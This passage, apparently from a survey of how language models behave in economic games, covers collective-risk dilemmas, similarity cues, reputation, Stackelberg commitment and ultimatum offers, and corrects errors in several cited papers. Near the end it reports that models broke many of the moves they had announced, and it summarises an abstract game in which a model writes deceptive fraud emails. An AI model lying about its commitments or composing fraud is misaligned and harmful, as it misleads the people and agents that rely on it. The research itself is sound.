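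The simplest way to reach the target is for each player to give 20 units over the game and keep 20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each player has 40 units but loses them with probability p, which leaves 40(1 − p) on average. Meeting the target is better when

20 > 40(1 − p)

so p must be above 0.5. At p = 0.1, players who give nothing keep 36 units on average, so meeting the target costs each of them 16.

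When p is between 0.5 and 1, the best response depends on the other players. If the other five give 20 units each, the group succeeds only if the sixth player also gives 20, so giving 20 is the best response. If the others give nothing, the sixth player cannot reach 120 alone and should keep everything. The group can therefore settle into an equilibrium in which everyone gives 20 or one in which nobody gives.

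Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five developers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B, the last two in versions without extended reasoning. Six copies of a model played ten games at each of eleven risk levels from 0 to 1. The original prompt did not say what the player should aim for. Another version used more neutral wording and told the model that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows how many of their 40 units players contributed on average:

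| Model | No stated goal, p = 0 | No stated goal, average of p = 0.1 and 0.9 | Selfish goal, p = 0 | Selfish goal, p = 0.1 | Selfish goal, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

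With no stated goal, every model except Grok gave about 20 units whenever there was any risk. Their average contributions above and below p = 0.5 differed by at most 0.2 units. People respond much more to the risk. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, half of the human groups met the target at p = 0.9, but none did at p = 0.1.

Four of the five models also contributed when p was zero and nobody's savings were in danger. Such a contribution costs the giver and helps no one, so neither caution nor concern for the group can explain it. Neutral wording alone barely changed these contributions, but stating the selfish goal nearly eliminated them for Claude and Gemini. Even with that goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and 20 at high risk.

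### Whether risk aversion explains the flat contributions

A very risk-averse player might reasonably pay for safety at any positive risk. 

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) measures risk aversion with a standard formula, in which a payoff of x is worth

x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

A risk-neutral player has r = 0, and a higher r means more risk aversion. In the collective-risk dilemma, such a player prefers meeting the target to giving nothing when 20^(1 − r) is greater than (1 − p) × 40^(1 − r), which simplifies to

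p > 1 − (1/2)^(1 − r)

for r below 1. The threshold is 0.5 when r = 0 and falls to 0.07 when r = 0.9. As r approaches 1, the player will pay to remove almost any risk.

The lottery results suggest much weaker risk aversion. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent of 7.57 corresponds to an r of about 0.29, which puts the threshold at 0.39. Newer OpenAI models were closer to risk-neutral. Risk aversion this weak would not justify giving 20 units at p = 0.1. However, the two experiments used mostly different models, and a model may be more cautious when it could lose everything it has saved.

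Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, in separate calls during the game, whether a player would earn more on average by giving 2 every round and meeting the target or by giving nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but kept contributing about the same amount. A very risk-averse player could do the same, so the contributions at zero risk are better evidence of a fixed habit. Models may settle on an equal split because it is an obvious solution. Removing the prompt's two hints about an equal split did not lower any model's contributions, but a model can still work out the split from the target.

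### Contributions beside other players

Giving a steady 20 units works well only if the rest of the group does the same. In self-play, Gemini reached the target every time, while Qwen reached it in 2 percent of games. Qwen's players usually gave 2 units for nine rounds and then nothing in the known last round, so their groups lost the benefit of what they had already given. Grok's groups always succeeded but kept contributing after the pool had passed 120. Grok players ended with an average expected payoff of 5.0 units, compared with 20.0 for Gemini and 25.5 for the best possible group play across all risk levels.

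To test whether models adapt to their partners, Huynh and colleagues grouped one model with five scripted players. In some groups the scripted players always gave 0, so the target was out of reach, and in others they always gave 4, so the group reached it without the model's help. Either way, the best response is to give nothing, but every model gave something. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions, while risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 percent. If a model always made the best response, risk would explain half of the variation.

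Uncertainty about how its partners will behave might lead a model to give early in the game, but it cannot justify giving after the result is certain. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost always stopped at that point, but Qwen and Grok gave another 8 to 16 units per game. Some of this extra giving may be due to poor arithmetic, because the prompt listed past contributions without adding them up.

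When a group splits contributions exactly equally, it can miss the target if one player gives less than its share. Five Gemini players with one Qwen player reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, and most of the failures happened because Qwen gave nothing in the last round. Claude players tend to give slightly more than necessary, so groups of them could cover the shortfall.

The player who gives least still earns the most within a group, because everyone faces the same pool and catastrophe. Qwen therefore became the most common model in a simulation where six agents copied higher earners. At p = 0.9, groups formed this way reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when the simulation picked models at random. In a population of 30 agents who met in random groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk because its groups were more successful.

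### Partners who reason alike

A player unsure what a partner will do may get a clue from how similar the two are. In the similarity-score experiment by Kundu and colleagues, six of the nine models reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 switched abruptly, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 changed over several steps. GPT-4o mixed both actions at every score.

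The simplest way to use such a score is to treat it as the probability s that the partner makes the same choice. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperator gets 3 if the partner also cooperates and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3s. A defector gets 1 if the partner also defects and 5 otherwise, for an average of s + 5(1 − s). Cooperating has the higher conditional expected payoff when

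3s > s + 5(1 − s)

so s must be above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

Kundu and colleagues propose a different model. They start with both players following the same strategy and check whether one would gain by changing it. The partner makes the same change with probability b and otherwise keeps to the original strategy. Suppose both players cooperate and one considers defecting with a small probability ε. Defecting alone would raise its payoff by 2, from 3 to 5, while the partner's defection would lower its payoff by 3. The change therefore raises its expected payoff by about 2ε and reduces it by about 3bε, so full cooperation is stable when b is at least 2/3.

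The two calculations give similar thresholds for these payoffs but very different ones when cooperation pays more. That makes it possible to check them against the models' behaviour:

| Payoffs (mutual cooperation, lone cooperator, lone defector, mutual defection) | Threshold if s is the chance of the same choice | Threshold in the model of Kundu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 5, 1 | 71% | 67% |
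| 2, 0, 3, 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 5, 0, 6, 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 10, 0, 11, 1 | 55% | 10% |

The main experiment used payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, and the switch observed between scores of 60 and 80 percent doesn't clearly favour either calculation. With the two more generous sets of payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully from scores of 10 to 30 percent, which fits the second calculation much better. Individual answers still vary. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the same-choice calculation at a score of 80 percent, getting 1.6 for cooperation and 1.4 for defection.

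Multiplying all payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference, as both calculations predict. Gemini switched abruptly near the 50 percent threshold at high reasoning effort and most gradually at low effort.

A causal decision theorist could object to both calculations because one player's choice does not cause the other's. On this view, even two identical players might not cooperate, since they could both notice that defection is dominant. GPT-5.4 mini argued this way at a similarity score of 100 percent. Kundu and colleagues intend their model to describe how language models decide, and do not claim that it is the rational way to decide.

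Some models also relied on scores even when the prompt explained that they came from random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma generally ignored these scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. Wording also affected the models' choices. When the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only at 0 percent difference.

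Adding a third player made cooperation harder. In a three-player public goods game, the proposed model again has a threshold of 50 percent, but only Gemini cooperated often, starting at about 60 percent. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated in more than 42 percent of cases.

### Reputation and facial expressions

People often judge an unfamiliar partner by reputation or facial expression. In October 2026, de Melo and colleagues tested whether these cues affect models in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Before the game, the prompt described the partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown. After each round, the model received a picture of the partner's face. A cooperative partner looked happy after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the model. A competitive partner showed the reverse, and a neutral partner's expression never changed.

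The table shows how strongly each factor affected cooperation, measured by partial eta squared. This is the share of the variation that a factor explains after removing the effects of the other factors, so the figures in a row need not add up to 1. "Strategy" compares the generous and extortionate scripts the partners followed.

| Player | Strategy | Reputation | Facial expression |
|---|---|---|---|
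| Claude 3.5 | 0.957 | 0.166 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.318 | 0.142 | 0.114 |
| GPT-4o | 0.717 | 0.660 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.954 | 0.385 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.863 | 0.238 | 0.039 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.685 | 0.248 | 0.011 |
| People | 0.183 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The partner's actual behaviour had the largest effect on every model. The figures for people are lower partly because people vary more than repeated runs of one model do, so the difference doesn't prove that people pay less attention to their partners.

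The three newer models cooperated in 61.9 percent of rounds with partners described as cooperative and 41.5 percent with those described as competitive. The experimenters had assigned these descriptions independently of the partners' strategies, so they did not predict how a partner would play. The models lacked this information, so relying on the description in the first round was reasonable. After several rounds, the partner's moves were better evidence. Early defections may still account for some of the gap, because they also affected how partners played later.

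Facial expressions had less effect on the newer models' choices. The older models averaged 54.6 percent cooperation with cooperative expressions and 43.6 percent with competitive ones. Expressions had no overall effect on cooperation among the newer models, although Gemini 3 still responded slightly. They continued to affect the newer models' predictions of what their partners would do, and could influence the models' choices when other cues conflicted.

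In the harmony game, cooperating always gives a higher payoff, so a player has no reason to consider reputation or expression. The game therefore tests whether models understand when such cues are relevant. The older models often defected, which suggests that they did consider them. GPT-4o once called defection safer because its partner had a competitive reputation and both had defected in the previous round. The newer models' perfect record comes from one run for each of the 18 combinations of strategy, reputation and expression.

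A model that always cooperates would also pass the harmony game test, but the newer models mostly defected against extortionate partners in the prisoner's dilemma. Together, the two games are good evidence that these models can tell when a partner's behaviour matters. However, the harmony game can only detect mistaken defection. The collective-risk dilemma with zero risk can detect the opposite mistake, contributing when it helps nobody. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 all made this mistake under the original prompt.

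### Whether uncertainty makes models more prosocial

In the collective-risk dilemma, most models contributed the same amount at a risk of p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9, even though meeting the target at low risk leaves the group worse off on average. Contributions should have risen with the risk if uncertainty about outcomes made models more prosocial. The models therefore appear to be failing to adjust to the risk rather than becoming more cooperative, although strong risk aversion could explain some of the contributions at positive risk.

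Models that are uncertain about a partner readily change their choices when they learn about its past moves, reputation or similarity to them. They sometimes adjust too much, for example by cooperating because of a random similarity score. More information can also reduce cooperation, such as when models learn that a partner is competitive.

The evidence on how models respond to uncertain endings is incomplete. Tewolde and colleagues found far more cooperation when each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another than when the game lasted a single round, but the gain could come from repetition itself. A cleaner experiment would compare a game of exactly ten rounds with one that has a 90 percent chance of continuing after each round, which also lasts ten rounds on average. More cooperation in the second game, especially in later rounds, would show that models respond to the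 uncertain ending.

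## Stackelberg games: what commitment is worth and how the theory is adapted to language models

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits first and the follower sees the commitment before choosing, whereas in most of the games so far the players choose at the same time. For example, a selling agent posts a fixed price, and a buying agent accepts or refuses it.

In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) requires that the leader be unable to go back on its commitment and that the follower see the commitment before moving. If the leader chooses first but the follower cannot see the choice, the players are in the same position as if they had moved simultaneously.

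### What a leader can gain

The follower only has to find its best response to a strategy it already knows. The leader has to predict that response for every strategy it could commit to, and then pick the strategy that pays it most. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, both do this correctly. Formally, a leader's strategy x* and a response rule f are an equilibrium if f(x) is a best response to every x, and

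u(x*, f(x*)) ≥ u(x, f(x)) for every x

where u is the leader's payoff. In a Nash equilibrium, a player compares its strategies while holding the other player's strategy fixed. A Stackelberg leader takes into account that the follower's choice will change with its own, so it may commit to something that is not a best response to what the follower ends up doing.

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, illustrate this with a small game. The leader chooses the row, and its payoff comes first:

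| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

In simultaneous play, Up is dominant for the leader because it gives 1 more than Down in either column. The follower expects Up and chooses Left, so the leader gets 2.

If the leader commits to Down, the follower gets 1 from Right and 0 from Left, so it chooses Right and the leader gets 3. The commitment has to bind because the leader would then rather switch to Up and get 4. If the leader merely said it would play Down, the follower would expect it to switch and choose Left.

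The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. Suppose it plays Up with probability p. The follower's average payoff is then p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it prefers Right when p is below 0.5. The leader gets

4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p

At p = 0.49, the leader's payoff is 3.49. At p = 0.5, the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3.5 if the follower chooses Right. Above 0.5, the follower switches to Left, and the leader's payoff drops to 1 + p, which is at most 2.

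*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyses the same payoffs and wrongly concludes that a leader restricted to deterministic policies gains nothing from commitment. Committing to Down raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3, and randomising can add at most another 0.5.

To earn that half point, the leader has to show the follower its probabilities before drawing an action. If the leader tosses a coin and the follower sees the result, the follower answers Up with Left and Down with Right. The leader then gets 2 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 2.5, which is worse than always committing to Down.

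Conitzer describes an efficient way to find the best commitment in any two-player game of this kind. For each action of the follower, a program finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those that make that action a best response. It then compares the results to find the one that gives the leader the most. In the example, Left is a best response when p is at least 0.5, and the leader can get at most 2. Right is a best response when p is at most 0.5, and the leader can get up to 3.5. No comparably fast method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium.

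Committing to a single action can also hurt the leader. A player who commits to rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose, but revealing a commitment to play each action with equal probability does no harm. In general, the best mixed commitment gives the leader at least as high a payoff as any Nash equilibrium, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour or the leader can adjust the commitment slightly to make the favourable response strictly better for the follower.

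In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader gains nothing by committing to an action or a mixed strategy, because the follower defects regardless. To benefit, the leader would have to commit to a rule that depends on the follower's choice, such as cooperating only if the follower does.

### How the follower breaks ties

The leader's payoff of 3.5 depends on what the follower does when Left and Right give it the same payoff. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower chooses whichever best response is better for the leader. In a weak one, it chooses whichever is worse. With weak tie-breaking, the leader gets 1.5 at p = 0.5, so it should choose p just below 0.5. But moving closer to 0.5 always raises its payoff (0.499 is better than 0.49), so no value below 0.5 is optimal. This game therefore has no weak equilibrium, although the leader can get as close to 3.5 as it likes.

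Researchers usually adopt the strong version for this reason, and argue that a tiny adjustment by the leader would make the follower strictly prefer the favourable action. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) shows that this argument can fail when the leader cannot adjust its probabilities freely. In the paper's example, a defender protects four targets with one guard who has to follow fixed patrol schedules. The defender's payoff in the strong equilibrium is −1/3, but commitments very close to the equilibrium one guarantee no more than about −2/3. The defender can guarantee almost −1/2 with a quite different commitment.

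Ties of this kind are normal when the best commitment is a mixture. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the leader's best commitment is almost certainly either a single action with a unique best response or a mixture to which the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off.

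This matters when the follower is a language model, which may not always pick the better of two nearly equal options. At p = 0.49, a follower who mistakenly chooses Left lowers its own payoff by only 0.02 but the leader's by 2. At p = 0.4, the same mistake lowers the follower's payoff by 0.2, so it is easier to notice, and the leader still gets 3.4 if the follower responds correctly. A cautious leader would accept this slightly lower payoff to make the follower's choice clearer.

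### Two firms choosing how much to produce

The standard economic example of a Stackelberg game is a market with two firms. Suppose they sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. A firm that produces q while its rival produces r earns

q(12 − q − r)

Its best response is to produce (12 − r)/2. If both choose at the same time, each is playing its best response when both produce 4. The price is then 4 and each earns 16.

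A leader knows that the follower will produce (12 − q)/2. Substituting this for r gives the leader a profit of

q(12 − q − (12 − q)/2) = 6q − q²/2

which is highest at q = 6. The follower produces 3 and the price falls to 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9. The leader gains by taking up so much of the market that the follower's best response is to shrink.

The firms would earn the most in total if they jointly produced 6 units, as a monopolist would. If they split this output equally, each firm produces 3 units and earns a profit of 18. This is the same profit the leader earns in the Stackelberg equilibrium and twice what the follower earns there.

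| | Leader's output | Follower's output | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous choice | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Even share of monopoly output | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Leader produces 3, follower best-responds | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 20.25 |

A leader that produces 3 earns more than 18 only if the follower produces less than 3. If the follower plays its best response of 4.5, the leader earns 13.5, so a self-interested leader has no reason to take this risk in a single round. A model that produces 3 may care about the follower's profit, expect the follower to hold back too, or have failed to work out the follower's response. The quantity alone doesn't distinguish these explanations. If both firms produce 3, buyers pay 6 instead of 3, so restraint is prosocial only towards the other firm.

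The leader's output of 6 is not a best response to the follower's 3. Once the follower has fixed its output, the leader could earn 20.25 by cutting its own to 4.5. A follower who expects this will not choose 3, so here too the leader's advantage depends on being unable to change its output.

### Choosing a prompt instead of an action

These calculations assume that each player sets its actions or probabilities directly. Someone who deploys a language model usually can't do this, and instead writes instructions that the model turns into behaviour. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) builds this step into the theory.

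In an LLM-Nash game, two players move simultaneously. Each has some private information I and a language model with fixed parameters θ, and chooses a prompt x from a set of available prompts. The model then takes action a with probability

P(a | I, x, θ)

A pair of prompts is a "reasoning equilibrium" if neither player can raise its average payoff by switching to another available prompt while the other player keeps its own. Zhu calls the resulting action probabilities the "behavioral equilibrium".

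If each player has a finite number of prompts, an equilibrium always exists, though the players may have to choose among their prompts at random. This follows from Nash's theorem, because each prompt can be treated as an action in an ordinary game. Zhu also proves that, against an opponent whose behaviour is fixed, a player who can set its action probabilities directly does at least as well as one who can only choose prompts. Prompts may not be able to produce every mix of probabilities.

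The same limit can be an advantage if the opponent knows about it and responds, because the limited set of prompts then works as a commitment. Suppose every prompt available to the row player in the matrix game leads its model to choose Down. A column player who knows this chooses Right, and the row player gets 3 instead of 2.

Zhu's rock-paper-scissors example contains an arithmetic error. Player A can choose a prompt that makes its model play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, or one that makes the probabilities equal. Player B's prompts lead to probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, or to equal probabilities. Zhu reports an average payoff of 0.075 for A when both players use their unequal mixtures, and calls this pair of prompts an equilibrium. If that payoff were right, the pair would not be an equilibrium, because B could reduce its loss to zero by switching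 to equal probabilities.

The correct average payoff is zero for all four pairs of prompts, so neither player can gain by switching prompts and every pair is an equilibrium. Zhu is still right that an equilibrium over a small set of prompts can lead to behaviour that is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Here, a player free to choose any action could exploit the unequal mixtures.

### Leaders and followers that use prompts

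Zhu extends the idea to games with an order of moves in *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025). A round proceeds as follows:

1. The leader chooses a prompt, and its model generates a message or other action.
2. The follower sees the message and chooses a prompt for its own model.
3. The follower's model produces a probability for each possible response, and the response determines both payoffs.

In equilibrium, the follower chooses the prompt that gives it the highest average payoff, given the message it has received. The leader chooses the prompt that gives it the highest average payoff, given how the follower will respond. To find that prompt, the leader needs to know the follower's model, information and way of choosing prompts.

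The follower sees the leader's message but not the prompt or the probabilities behind it. This rules out the gain from committing to a mixture. Suppose a prompt makes the leader's model play Up 49 percent of the time in the matrix game. A follower who sees only the chosen row answers Up with Left and Down with Right, so the leader gets

0.49 × 2 + 0.51 × 3 = 2.51

If the follower could see the probabilities instead, the leader would get 3.49. Zhu's framework therefore describes commitment to a visible action, but not to a policy.

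The theory also needs a rule for ties, because two responses can give the follower the same highest payoff while the leader's payoff differs greatly between them. In that case, one of the follower's best prompts may produce the first response and another the second. Zhu's claim that all of the follower's best prompts lead to the same behaviour, which is stated without proof, is therefore false when there is a tie.

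### A leader that has to guess the follower's response

In practice, a leader rarely knows how the follower's language model works, so Zhu defines a conjectural version in which the leader relies on its own model of the follower. The idea does not depend on language models, and *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) defines a similar equilibrium for games in which several leaders hold conjectures about one another and about a follower.

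In Zhu's version, the leader has a family of possible response models, each of which assigns probabilities to the follower's responses after every message. In equilibrium, the leader's prompt is the best one according to its chosen response model, and that model fits the follower's actual behaviour at least as well as any other in the family.

Zhu measures the fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If the leader's model gives response d a probability of q(d) after some message, and the true probability is p(d), the divergence is

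Σ q(d) log(q(d) / p(d))

The leader averages this over the messages its own prompt produces, so its model needs to be accurate only for those messages.

Suppose the leader in the two-firm example believes that the follower will produce 4 units whatever the leader does. The leader's best choice is then to produce 4 itself, and the follower's best response is also 4. This outcome matches the leader's belief, so the leader has no reason to revise it. It earns 16 and never finds out that if it had produced 6, the follower would have cut its output to 3 and the leader would have earned 18. The leader can avoid this outcome only by trying other quantities or by using a family of response models that excludes the mistaken belief.

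### What the frameworks leave unmeasured

Zhu illustrates the Stackelberg version with targeted email fraud. The leader's model writes a deceptive message, the follower's model judges whether it is genuine, and the leader revises its view of the follower based on which messages succeed. The example applies the definitions to a game in which the leader's action is a piece of text and the two sides have opposed interests.

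The example gives no evidence about how often such a fraud would work. Zhu reports a success rate of about 25 percent, but this is the product of two assumed probabilities, 0.94 that the leader's model writes a particular message and 0.27 that the follower falls for it. Zhu did not run any models to estimate these probabilities, and did not check whether other prompts would work better than the chosen ones.

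The frameworks could still guide an experiment. A researcher could give each player ten prompts, have models play every pair of prompts many times, and put the average payoffs in a table. An ordinary program could then find the equilibrium. For the conjectural version, the researcher could fit a model of the follower to the follower's replies to some messages, then test its predictions on messages the leader had not sent.

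The harder problem is that a player can write endlessly many prompts. Garrido-Merchán notes that nobody has characterised this space of strategies, so it is unclear what we can infer about the full game from an equilibrium among a few sampled prompts. A prompt outside the sample might beat all of them. The results would also apply only to the tested models, because the same prompt can produce different behaviour in a new release.

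Other researchers use Stackelberg games to train models. *Beyond Local vs. External* (2026) describes several such methods, including one that treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a game between the model being trained and the model that scores its answers. These methods use the leader–follower structure to improve training, not to predict how the finished model will play as a leader or follower.

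### Why commitment is hard when the follower cannot see the policy

An agent can lead without revealing how it makes decisions if its action is visible and final. For example, if a firm's agent has irreversibly produced 6 units, the follower only needs to know that quantity to choose its response. In an experiment, the software shows the leader's move to the follower and prevents the leader from changing it, so the follower does not have to trust the leader.

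The leader loses this advantage if the follower cannot see its output. A follower that expects the leader to produce 4 also produces 4. A leader that produces 6 instead pushes the price down to 2 and earns 12, less than the 16 it would earn by producing 4.

Even a slightly unreliable view of the leader's action can cause trouble. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that a small amount of noise in what the follower observes eliminates the first mover's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which has these payoffs, with the leader's first:

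| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

C is dominant for the leader, so when the players move simultaneously, both choose C and the leader gets 4. If the follower can see the leader's choice perfectly, the leader commits to S, the follower responds with S, and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose the follower sees the leader's choice correctly 99 percent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader plays S, it treats any sign of C as an error and still responds with S. The leader can then switch to C and get 6, so the follower was wrong to be certain. The only equilibrium without randomisation is for both to play C.

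*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, a reply to Bagwell, shows that his conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. It proves that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In Turocy's version, the leader plays S 99 percent of the time in this equilibrium. The follower always plays S after a signal of S, and plays S about half the time after a signal of C. The leader gets about 4.99 on average, nearly the full value of commitment. This equilibrium survives as long as the signal is at least 75 percent accurate, but the equilibrium in which both play C also remains.

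People do not seem to lose the advantage as easily as Bagwell's argument implies. *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, an experiment with four versions of a similar game, found no support for the argument among experienced players.

Observing the leader may also take up some of the follower's resources, such as time or computing. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if observing lowers the follower's payoff even slightly, the outcome has the same payoffs as if the leader's action were invisible. A follower who is already sure what the leader will do has no reason to look, so the leader has no reason to keep its commitment.

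A mixed strategy is harder to observe than a single action, because each round reveals only one draw from it. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies a follower who estimates the leader's probabilities from a limited number of past moves. In the first matrix game, suppose the leader plays Up 49 percent of the time and the follower has seen 100 moves. There is about a 38 percent chance that more than half of those moves were Up, in which case the follower wrongly chooses Left. Overall, the leader averages about 2.7, less than it would get by always playing Down. If the leader plays Up 40 percent of the time, the follower makes this mistake in only about 2 percent of cases, and the leader averages about 3.37.

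*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) studies games in which followers can tell only some of the leader's actions apart. In its simulations, a little observability provided most of the benefit of full observability, but in the worst cases a small loss of observability greatly reduced that benefit.

A language-model agent's policy consists of its model, instructions and settings, but the other side usually sees only its messages and moves. Even an honest description of the policy may not stay true, because the operator can rewrite the prompt or replace the model. Garrido-Merchán writes that a leader that can be retrained is not committed. The agent's announcements are also weak evidence of what it will do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Lie* that three recent models broke between 0 and 98.6 percent of their announced moves, depending on the model and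 the game.

An outside penalty can make an announcement believable. In the first matrix game, Up always gives the leader a payoff 1 higher than Down. If the leader gives a third party a deposit worth more than 1 that it loses if it plays Up, it will prefer Down, and the follower can safely choose Right. The follower then needs to verify only the deposit and the move, not the leader's policy.

An agent can also hand its decisions to a program that the other side can read. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies games in which language models write and exchange such programs. Each program can take the other's code into account, so a model can commit to a rule such as cooperating only with programs that will cooperate in return. This makes cooperation possible in equilibrium even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion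 in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) found that equilibria could sustain more cooperation when programs were more transparent to each other.

The follower still has to understand the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. The models made more mistakes on programs that choose at random, so a commitment to a mixed strategy may be harder to convey even when the follower can read the whole policy. The follower also needs assurance that the program it read is the one that will make the move.

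## How models behave as first and second movers

Researchers have tested language models as leaders and followers mostly through bargaining, where the moves are simple.

### Offers in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. Each gets its share if the responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise. The proposer is a leader because its offer is visible and final. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so by backward induction the proposer should offer as little as possible. But people offer about 40 percent on average and often reject offers below 20 percent, as Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) note in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*.

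In February 2026, Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, reported results for GPT-5 mini and five open models, with stakes from $10 to $10,000. The prompt stated whether the model was playing for itself or advising a person, and whether the other side was a person or an AI. The researchers ran each combination 50 times. They also asked the models, as responders, for the smallest share they would accept. The averages, in percent of the total, are:

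| Model | Share offered | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

The offers behind these averages varied widely between conditions. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92 percent of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but about 20 percent when it advised a person. Four of the six models offered more to people than to AIs, while Gemma offered them much less than it offered AIs. For four models, each tenfold increase in the stake lowered the share offered by 5 to 13 percentage points. Gemma's share rose with the stake, and GPT-5 mini's did not change.

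### Why some models offer more than half

Araujo and Uhlig first suggested that training models to be helpful and polite could explain offers above 50 percent. In a revised abstract, they attribute these offers to the risk of rejection. The models' explanations support this. For example, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give an AI $9 to make acceptance more likely.

That advice makes sense only if the proposer thinks the responder has less than a 20 percent chance of accepting an equal split of $10. At 20 percent, proposing the split is worth 0.2 × $5 = $1 on average, the same as keeping $1 for certain. Mistral was willing to accept 47 percent on average, so its advice was a poor prediction of how even a copy of itself would respond.

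### How much money proposers forgo

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much of the achievable payoff each proposer gave up. Suppose the responder accepts any share of at least t. The proposer can then keep at most 1 − t, and by offering a larger share s it loses this fraction of its best payoff:

(s − t) / (1 − t)

If the proposing model offers less than a threshold t, it loses everything. The researchers assumed that t is 25 percent for human responders. For AI responders, they used the proposing model's own average acceptable share in the same situation.

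When the models played for themselves against an AI, GPT-5 mini gave up 8 percent of the achievable payoff, Mistral gave up 11 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B gave up 96 percent. Against a person, GPT-5 mini's loss rose to 60 percent and Mistral's to 65 percent. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that these larger losses may come from training that makes models too accommodating.

GPT-5 mini's published offers to people, by contrast, averaged only about 16 percent, so most fell below the assumed threshold and counted as rejected. When Gemma advised one person facing another, it offered almost nothing and so lost its entire payoff. The measure therefore combines two opposite mistakes, giving away too much and offering too little.

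The loss estimate also counts a tiny shortfall as a total loss. When GPT-5 mini advised a person facing an AI, both its offers and the shares it would accept were around 1 percent, but its estimated loss was 96 percent. Assuming a fixed threshold for people is also questionable when the stakes are high. In an earlier experiment in India, people rejected low offers less often when more money was at stake, so a person might well accept $1,600 out of $10,000.

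### Whether proposers anticipate rejection

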